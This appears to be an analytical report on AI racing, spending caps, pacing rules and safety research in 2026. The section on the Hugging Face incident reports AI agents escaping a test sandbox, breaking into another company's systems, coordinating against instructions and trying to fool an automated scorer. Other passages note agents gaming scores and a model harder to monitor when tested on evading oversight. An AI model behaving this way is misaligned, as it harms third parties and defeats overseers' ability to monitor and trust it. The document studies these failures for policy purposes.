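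The amount of dedicated safety research depends on how the government writes the rule. If the cap halves both budgets, the lab does less safety research per model than before, because halving the budget does not double the time between models. The lab might also spend its whole allowance of 50 on capability research. This would bring each model forward by only about two weeks, but that could matter in a close race. Exempting safety research from the cap removes the incentive to do this.

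With one model every 24 months, the lab could keep up on a quarter of its former capability spending. If it put a tenth of the savings into safety, its safety spending per model would rise from 12 to about 26. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, similarly assumes that slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time but prolongs exposure to danger at each level.

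However, the table measures spending, and knowledge may grow more slowly. If researchers have already learned most of what they can from the current model, another year of studying it adds little.

### Lessons from the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what the company learned. Redwood Research and METR, both independent research organisations, published their own investigation the same day.

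Some of the lessons probably did require capable models. Agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to share discoveries and divide the work. OpenAI believes this behaviour came from training in which agents worked in teams. The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 test problems, and these made up 93 per cent of the problems the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

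Other lessons concerned knowledge that OpenAI already had. It had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. An internal team had also noticed early signs in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know what those signs meant. A slower pace would have helped only if staff had used the extra time to follow up such warnings.

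Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They found that the agents could already produce answers to the test and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Press accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The investigators' finding came from existing records and did not require building a stronger model.

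David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi quotes his view that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that rules won't work without a change of culture. If he is right, new safety knowledge will do less good than it could, no matter how labs obtain it.

Some of what labs learn from stronger models also helps them only with dangers that those models introduced. Suppose a new model adds expected harm of 10, and its developers learn enough to remove 6 of it. The knowledge is worth 6, but society is still 4 worse off before counting the model's other benefits. In July, Hugging Face suffered some of the harm that OpenAI learned from.

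Knowledge about one model can also be less useful for the next. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that the share of misaligned outcomes in one of OpenAI's tests fell from 18.8 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when OpenAI tested its ability to evade oversight. Although Astra apparently behaves better, monitoring written reasoning, which would have caught the July attack, may be less effective with it.

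OpenAI's new monitoring system also adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it monitors, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Under a cap on all computing, a lab already at its limit would have to cut the monitored work by about a sixth. Excluding monitoring from the cap would avoid penalising the labs that do the most of it.

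### Automated safety researchers

In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether AI models could speed up alignment research (work on making AI behave as people intend) as much as they speed up the development of their successors. If they could, spending on frontier models would also pay for better automated safety researchers.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, acting as researchers, could reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open-weight models with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters. The misbehaviours included deception, social bias and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

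For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and applied it to the small model for about 30 minutes. The method then received a score based on several benchmarks. Methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions did not count. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

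Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while the researchers closed 20 per cent.

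The humans were at a disadvantage because they could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky results. For three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people should choose what to measure, let agents search for promising methods and then refine those methods.

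The more serious limit is that the agents need something to measure, and there is no benchmark for a failure that nobody has discovered. The paper's title refers only to "well-characterized" failures, which makes it more cautious than the title of the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents also cheated in 2.4 per cent of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in case chance produced a higher score. Chen and colleagues caught these attempts, but warn that a model that optimized more strongly for high scores could manipulate the evaluation.

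This kind of research needs an advanced model to run the experiments, but the models it studies can be small. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960, plus the hardware for training. A cap on frontier training would still allow many such experiments, although it would delay more capable agents.

An AI model doing alignment research need not be more advanced than the model it is working on. In an early test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on a behavioural test, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The test covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so it does not show that the unfinished version was nearly as safe overall as the released one.

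Chen and colleagues expect harder problems to take longer. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. They worry that safety will then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. In that case, safety research would still take time even with automated researchers, and a slower pace would help more than a larger budget.

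### How much of the spending goes to safety

Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its AI research and development computing for safety work between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The estimate covers one week at one lab and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work.

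Probably the best argument that the race pays for safety research is that even a small share of a fast-growing budget can fund a lot of it. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is quadrupling each year. If the shares for research and for safety stayed the same, spending on computing for safety would quadruple too.

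Racing produces safety knowledge, but it is an expensive way to get it. If a lab splits each additional dollar of research computing the way it splits its existing budget, 6 cents go to safety and 94 cents to capabilities that make more safety work necessary. A government that wanted the safety work could pay for it directly. A lab that had to halve its research computing could do as much safety work as before by raising safety's share from 6 to 12 per cent.

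Safety work takes staff as well as computing. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggests that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Based on her figures, which she calls a rough estimate, safety also appears to be a small part of what labs do.

Published research can make safety look like a larger share of a lab's work than it is. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish its capability research, because it did not want to speed up progress. Safety therefore probably makes up a larger share of its papers than of its work. For everyone outside the company, though, the published research matters most. Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks, so other labs can try the same approach without repeating the work. Requiring labs to publish safety results could increase this benefit without increasing spending.

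### Dangerous capabilities spread too

Rivals and outsiders also acquire capabilities that can do harm. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated that recent open-weight models perform about as well at the skills needed for cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It put the lag at six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

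The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the results also do not show how the models would do against a well-defended company.

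The lag may be longer for the newest capabilities. AISI cautioned against using its results to predict whether open-weight models would soon match the large advances that two closed models made in April 2026. The Decoder reports that in a later test by AISI and its US counterpart, Kimi K3 did better than any earlier open-weight model but remained far behind the leading US models. Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without refusing.

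Safety measures spread less easily than capabilities. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests and ban users. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can run a copy unmonitored, and can often remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's improved monitoring therefore does not protect against an open-weight model that an attacker runs privately. The harm done with such models counts against the value of the safety knowledge that racing produces.

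Open-weight models also have benefits beyond their low price. AISI uses them for safety research that requires access to a model's weights. The labs that warn about open-weight models have a commercial interest in doing so, because these models compete with their own. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the safety concerns are genuine, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. AISI sells no models, so its estimate is less open to suspicion of commercial bias.

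AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. A slower pace could lengthen or shorten this time. Suppose closed models would reach a dangerous capability in month 12 and open-weight models in month 17. If a rule delays the closed models by three months and the open-weight developers depend on copying them, both dates move by three months and defenders still have five months. If the open-weight developers make progress independently, they still reach the capability in month 17, and defenders have only two months.

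A spending cap could have the same effect if it slowed the leaders but was too high to affect followers with smaller budgets. To preserve the five months, a government would have to slow the followers too or give defenders access to the closed models before release.

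## Slower pace or less spending, 2026

A government that wants less waste needs labs to use fewer resources, while one that wants more time to prepare for dangerous capabilities needs them to arrive later. *Pace* here means how fast frontier capability advances in calendar time. Labs can spend less without slowing down much if they learn to do more with each chip, and they can slow down without spending less if they use their chips for something other than research.

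### What halving a budget does to dates

Suppose that labs have steady training budgets and all halve them on the same day. Better algorithms meanwhile triple what a unit of computing can do each year, close to the 3.2-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated. If progress depends on effective computing, meaning the budget multiplied by this efficiency, the labs are back where they started once efficiency has doubled. This takes

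12 · ln 2/ln 3 = 7.6 months

The labs save half of their former budgets from then on, but each later model arrives only 7.6 months late.

A one-off cut delays models even less if budgets are growing. Anthropic's computing bill has been quadrupling every year. If all budgets grew that fast, effective computing would grow twelvefold a year, and halving every budget would delay each model by 3.3 months.

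A cap fixed in dollars slows the labs much more, because it also stops budgets from growing. Under a cap at half of today's budget, the labs need 2.9 years to make the progress they would otherwise have made in one, and 5.2 years to make the progress they would have made in two. Most of the delay comes from the lost growth, since even a cap at today's full budget would stretch one year of progress to 2.3 years.

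These figures hold only if efficiency improves at the same rate whatever labs spend, but some of the improvement comes from experiments that use computing. If halving budgets reduced the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to twofold, labs would need 12 months to get back to where they started, and they would fall further behind after that.

### Slowing down with the same chips

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which Li Gan of Texas A&M University completed in November 2026, treats pace separately from spending. It takes each lab's computing power as given and models how the lab divides it among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Three labs go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each lab puts 50 per cent of its computing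 power into capability research, 5 per cent into safety research and 45 per cent into serving customers, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing used for research only doubles its pace, and that each lab's total computing doubles every six months. If x is the percentage that goes to capability research, the takeoff period lasts T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 · √(50/x)

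Halving the research share from 50 to 25 per cent lengthens the period from 18 months to only 22.1. The period would be 25.5 months if the stock of chips were constant, but the stock grows, so a slower lab has more chips at each stage than a faster one.

Slowing down in this way saves no money, since the labs buy the same chips at the same time and use more of them for customers. Under the common rule in Gan's main calibration, labs use only 0.06 per cent of their computing for research and the period lasts 69 months. By then each lab has about 2,900 times as much computing as at the start, compared with eight times after 18 months. The total computing used for research falls only by about half, because most of the research happens late, when chips are plentiful. The model includes no prices or customer demand, so it cannot show whether anybody would want to use so much computing.

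### What makes a lab accept a month's delay

In the model, a system of a given capability is dangerous for as long as it is in use, and training a stronger one adds danger because nobody yet knows its properties. Knowledge from safety research reduces both dangers at every later stage. Delay therefore prolongs exposure to existing systems but lets labs reach each stage knowing more. Gan calls the net reduction in danger from a month's delay the value of a month. If it is 1 per cent, arriving a month later multiplies the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by about 1.01.

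Suppose three labs are level. The winner gets a prize worth 300, and each lab also has a business worth 100. A catastrophe would destroy the prize and the businesses. Without one, each lab's expected value is 200. In Gan's calibration, a month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. If only one lab arrives a month late, its chance of winning falls from 33.3 to 31.7 per cent, which lowers its expected value by about 5. Discounting lowers it by another 0.5, so the delay reduces the lab's expected value by about 2.75 per cent.

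In return, the lab's own system becomes safer, but that system accounts for only a third of the total danger. The lab accepts the delay only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75, or 8.3 per cent. If all three labs delay together, nobody's odds change and each loses only 0.5. They should then accept the delay as long as a month is worth 0.25 per cent. In general, a racing lab accepts another month when

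V ≥ N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π

where V is the value of a month, N the number of labs and r the monthly discount rate. The strength of a month's head start is κ, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. Under a common rule, the condition is just V ≥ r. Of the 8.3 per cent in the example, 7.5 is business stealing, 0.5 comes from the danger that each lab ignores and 0.25 is discounting.

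| | Share of computing for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11 per cent | 27.7 months | 53 per cent |
| Three racing labs | 50 per cent | 18 months | 75 per cent |
| Four or five racing labs | 95 per cent | 14.6 months | 81 per cent |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33 per cent | 55 months | 12 per cent |
| Common rule | 0.06 per cent | 69 months | 6 per cent |
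| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7 per cent | 30 months | 47 per cent |

Removing the reward for speed closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. But if the labs first had to account fully for the danger from their own research, removing the reward would close only 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates gives every private gain from speed three times as much weight relative to that danger.

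### Restraint by one lab, and publication by all

If one lab alone adopts the 0.06 per cent share, its rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Milder restraint by one lab alone does about as badly, since going down to 10 per cent achieves 30 per cent of the reduction that a common 10 per cent limit would.

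In Gan's model, publishing all capability findings immediately slows labs as much as the common rule does. No lab can get ahead, so none can win the prize by being faster. A lab that does more research also makes every lab arrive sooner and adds to the danger they all share, so it faces the same trade-off as the industry. Similarly, labs in Guerra and colleagues' model spend less when their work helps rivals catch up.

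Real publication would fall short of this, as Gan acknowledges. Any lag gives the publishing lab a head start, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals read what labs publish. Labs already disagree about the last point. In July 2026 several signed a letter in favour of open-weight models. Anthropic did not, and according to Willison it warned in its own statement about authoritarian governments and misuse. Releasing weights reveals less than publishing every research finding, so even the labs that signed were not offering what Gan's model requires.

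### What the result depends on

The 75 per cent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also tries 25 per cent. With 25 per cent, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8 per cent with a research share of 0.72 per cent, which by the formula means a takeoff period of about 48 months. A racing lab accepts a month's delay if it is worth 1.7 per cent, instead of 8.3 per cent. Removing the reward for speed closes 69 per cent of the gap if done first and 20 per cent if done second, so on average the ignored danger now explains more of the gap than the reward does.

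The calibration fails below about 12 per cent, because labs would then put more than half of their computing into research even if speed won them nothing. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent, but argues that his figure should be higher because it applies only to a takeoff at full speed.

Gan also chose the strength of the contest rather than estimating it. He assumed that racing labs choose a research share of 50 per cent, then set the strength at the level that produces that share. He assumed the benefit of delay too, choosing a speed of safety research at which a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. If time brought no new safety knowledge, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

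The common rule maximises the labs' own gains. Like the earlier models of AI races, it leaves out users and bystanders. But Gan's figures also show what would be best if the loss from a month's delay were greater than the 0.25 per cent the labs lose. The table gives this loss as a share of everything a catastrophe would destroy.

| Cost of a month's delay | Best research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
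|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 per cent | 0.06 per cent | 69 months | 6 per cent |
| 0.75 per cent | 0.33 per cent | 55 months | 12 per cent |
| 2.75 per cent | 3.1 per cent | 37 months | 33 per cent |
| 8.3 per cent | 50 per cent | 18 months | 75 per cent |

The race is therefore at the right speed only if society loses about a twelfth (8 per cent) of all it has to lose with each month of delay. In the earlier example, a year's delay cost 5 per cent of a year's world income and a catastrophe cost 100 years' income, so a month's delay cost about 0.004 per cent of what society had to lose. Bostrom's concern for people who will die while they wait raises the figure, but somebody with a 3 per cent annual chance of dying would still put it at only 0.25 per cent a month.

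### Comparing the instruments

The table compares ways to restrain labs. The first two rows use the example with threefold efficiency gains and fourfold budget growth, and the others use Gan's formula, so the directions of the effects are more comparable than their sizes.

| Instrument | Effect on spending | Effect on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Tax that halves training budgets, which then grow as before | Halves it | 3 months later |
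| Cap at half of today's training budget | Halves it and stops its growth | Almost 2 years later for a model that was a year away |
| Common limit on the research share | None | 4 months later at 25 per cent, 51 at 0.06 per cent |
| One-year pause in capability research at the start of the takeoff | None | 5 months later |
| The same pause halfway to full capability | None | 11 months later |
| Required safety share of 25 per cent | None | 2 months earlier |
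| Immediate publication of all findings | None | Up to 51 months later |

A one-year pause at the start delays arrival by only five months. The labs keep adding chips during the pause, so they lose the year in which they have the fewest and resume with four times as many. A pause at the halfway point, which racing labs reach after about 15 months, delays arrival by nearly the full year because little research remains by then. It also gives the labs time to learn before the most dangerous stage. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of a full-speed takeoff. But the labs already have a fairly dangerous system in use during this pause.

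Requiring labs to put 25 per cent of their computing into safety lowers the risk from 75 to 54 per cent, but labs also race harder, raising capability research to 75 per cent of their computing and leaving none for customers. They do so because the model leaves out customers' payments. A lab that needed the revenue would probably take some of the safety computing from research instead, so the earlier arrival in the table deserves little weight. The more robust finding is that a rule about safety work does not change a lab's reward for arriving first.

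A spending cap can also be combined with a limit on the share of computing used for research. The limit alone delays AI without saving resources, while a cap on all computing saves resources but lets labs protect their research by cutting service to customers. With both in place, a lab could not make up for having fewer chips by using a larger share of them for research.

### Whether labs could keep to a slower pace

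Gan assumes that somebody enforces the common rule. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh examine when two companies would slow down without enforcement. Each company can change speed at any time, whereas companies in their other 2026 paper could stop only once. A safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a company can advance at top speed. A disaster is possible only while the more advanced company is above the threshold, so the companies can avoid all risk by advancing no faster than the threshold rises.

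Suppose the companies discount profits at 10 per cent a year, and their profits grow by 6 per cent a year if both race. If safety advances at half their top speed and they keep pace with it, profits grow by 3 per cent a year, and their future profits are worth 1/(0.10 − 0.03), or 14.3 times a year's current profit. If they race at a constant hazard of 6 per cent a year, their future profits are worth 1/(0.10 − 0.06 + 0.06), or 10 times. Pacing is better for both whenever the hazard is above 3 per cent a year, or above 1.5 per cent if safety advances at three-quarters of top speed.

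Companies may still choose to race. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium but pacing is not. At intermediate levels, both are equilibria, so companies that expect each other to race will race, even though both would be better off pacing. Racing stops being an equilibrium only at high levels, where a company that is ahead prefers to wait for safety or its rival to catch up, because its own system determines the danger.

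Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, but a race is still possible even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can go. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a company that can develop a system for some time before its rival sees it can build a larger lead before the rival responds. Holding finished models back from release, as several labs did in 2026, could therefore undermine trust unless someone can inspect what the labs have developed internally.

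The model leaves out any link between spending and safety, since the threshold rises at the same rate whatever the companies do. It also assumes that a disaster costs the companies only their profits. If they cared about harm to others as well, pacing would be easier to sustain.

### What labs and governments did in 2026

OpenAI paused its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, later said labs might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

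On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They did not yet ask anybody to slow down. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

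By August, OpenAI had again paused development of its most advanced models, and Anthropic had also held models back. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) thinks that fear of losing control may explain the lull. Cynics, he writes, would say instead that the labs may want to keep out later rivals, may want to limit spending before they sell shares to the public, or may have run out of computing power. A lull caused by a shortage of computing power would end as soon as new data centres opened.

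In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies and governments in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, and that they then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed him.

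Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and Beijing called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check that they work, an independent external auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not mention speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up as it did before. The audits could still reduce risk by improving safety work.

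The four largest technology companies still increased their spending plans during the year, by roughly $80 billion or more. xAI raised $20 billion to expand its computing, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. This is consistent with the labs' requests, since neither the letter nor Amodei's proposal called for lower spending.

Amodei (2026) made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. He prefers limits on capability to limits on computing, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He also wants a law barring labs from using a much more capable model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January,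 according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

A waiting period sets a lab back by less than the length of the wait, because the lab can keep using its previous model. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it 2.4 times as fast. A 90-day wait then sets the lab back 15 days, and a 14-day wait about two. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, the 90-day wait sets the lab back 72 days. The rule therefore causes little delay in ordinary times and much more when AI is improving itself quickly, the situation Amodei wants to prevent. METR found in November that AI was helping Anthropic's models to improve nearly twice as fast.

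Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, closer to the year or two Amodei hoped for, though the actual delay would be shorter for the reason above.

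Outsiders also cannot check what Anthropic did. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so some delay probably occurred. Meanwhile, it released new models in September and November. Embedded evaluators could settle such doubts, but thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that labs have not given them full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets.

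### How much delay China's position allows

The main argument against a US slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, put the US lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Amodei partly accepts this premise, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead.

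*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published in October by the research group Forethought, argues that the lead in computing matters more than the lead in models. It defines pacing as limiting the computing that labs use for research while they continue to serve customers. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing as China, and that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. That would make the US lab's research about 1.9 times as fast, in line with Gan's assumption about returns. The US lab could match the Chinese lab's research with under a third of its own computing and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

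Parrack adds that a steadier pace might cause little delay. Pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a lead is of little use if China can steal the models. This supports spending more on security, but it does not show that careful labs would be as fast as careless labs that got lucky.

He considers three objections. China might pool its computing while US companies could not, export controls on chips might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* makes the first objection, arguing that what matters is how much computing one Chinese lab can gather. If four US labs share the American computing equally and a single Chinese project has all of China's, each US lab has 2.25 times as much as the project and does research 1.5 times as fast. If a rule then halved the US labs' research computing, they would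 do research only 6 per cent faster than the project. CSIS also expects training a frontier model to take millions of chips by 2030, which would make it harder for China to keep up without imports.

China's progress also depends partly on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese labs could not learn from American models and methods. Limits on research would therefore shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. If US labs only held back finished models for longer, the real gap might not shrink, because Chinese labs would have less to copy. These estimates are uncertain, and Anthropic and OpenAI have recently made copying harder.

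For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a US lead over China would be enough and found that nobody had a clear answer. If the answer is always "larger", a lead can never justify slowing down. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that a lead is also worth having because China is more likely to cooperate on safety if it is clearly behind.

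Gan's formula gives a rough idea of how long US labs could delay without losing their lead. Suppose that Chinese labs did not slow down. A limit of 25 per cent on research would delay US labs by four months, less than any of these estimates of their lead. A limit of 7.7 per cent would delay them by 12 months, and they would stay ahead only if copying stopped. In the version of the model with a 75 per cent risk, that limit would lower the danger from their own systems to 47 per cent. The 69-month path, with its 6 per cent risk, would take over four years longer than the race, so China would have to slow down too.
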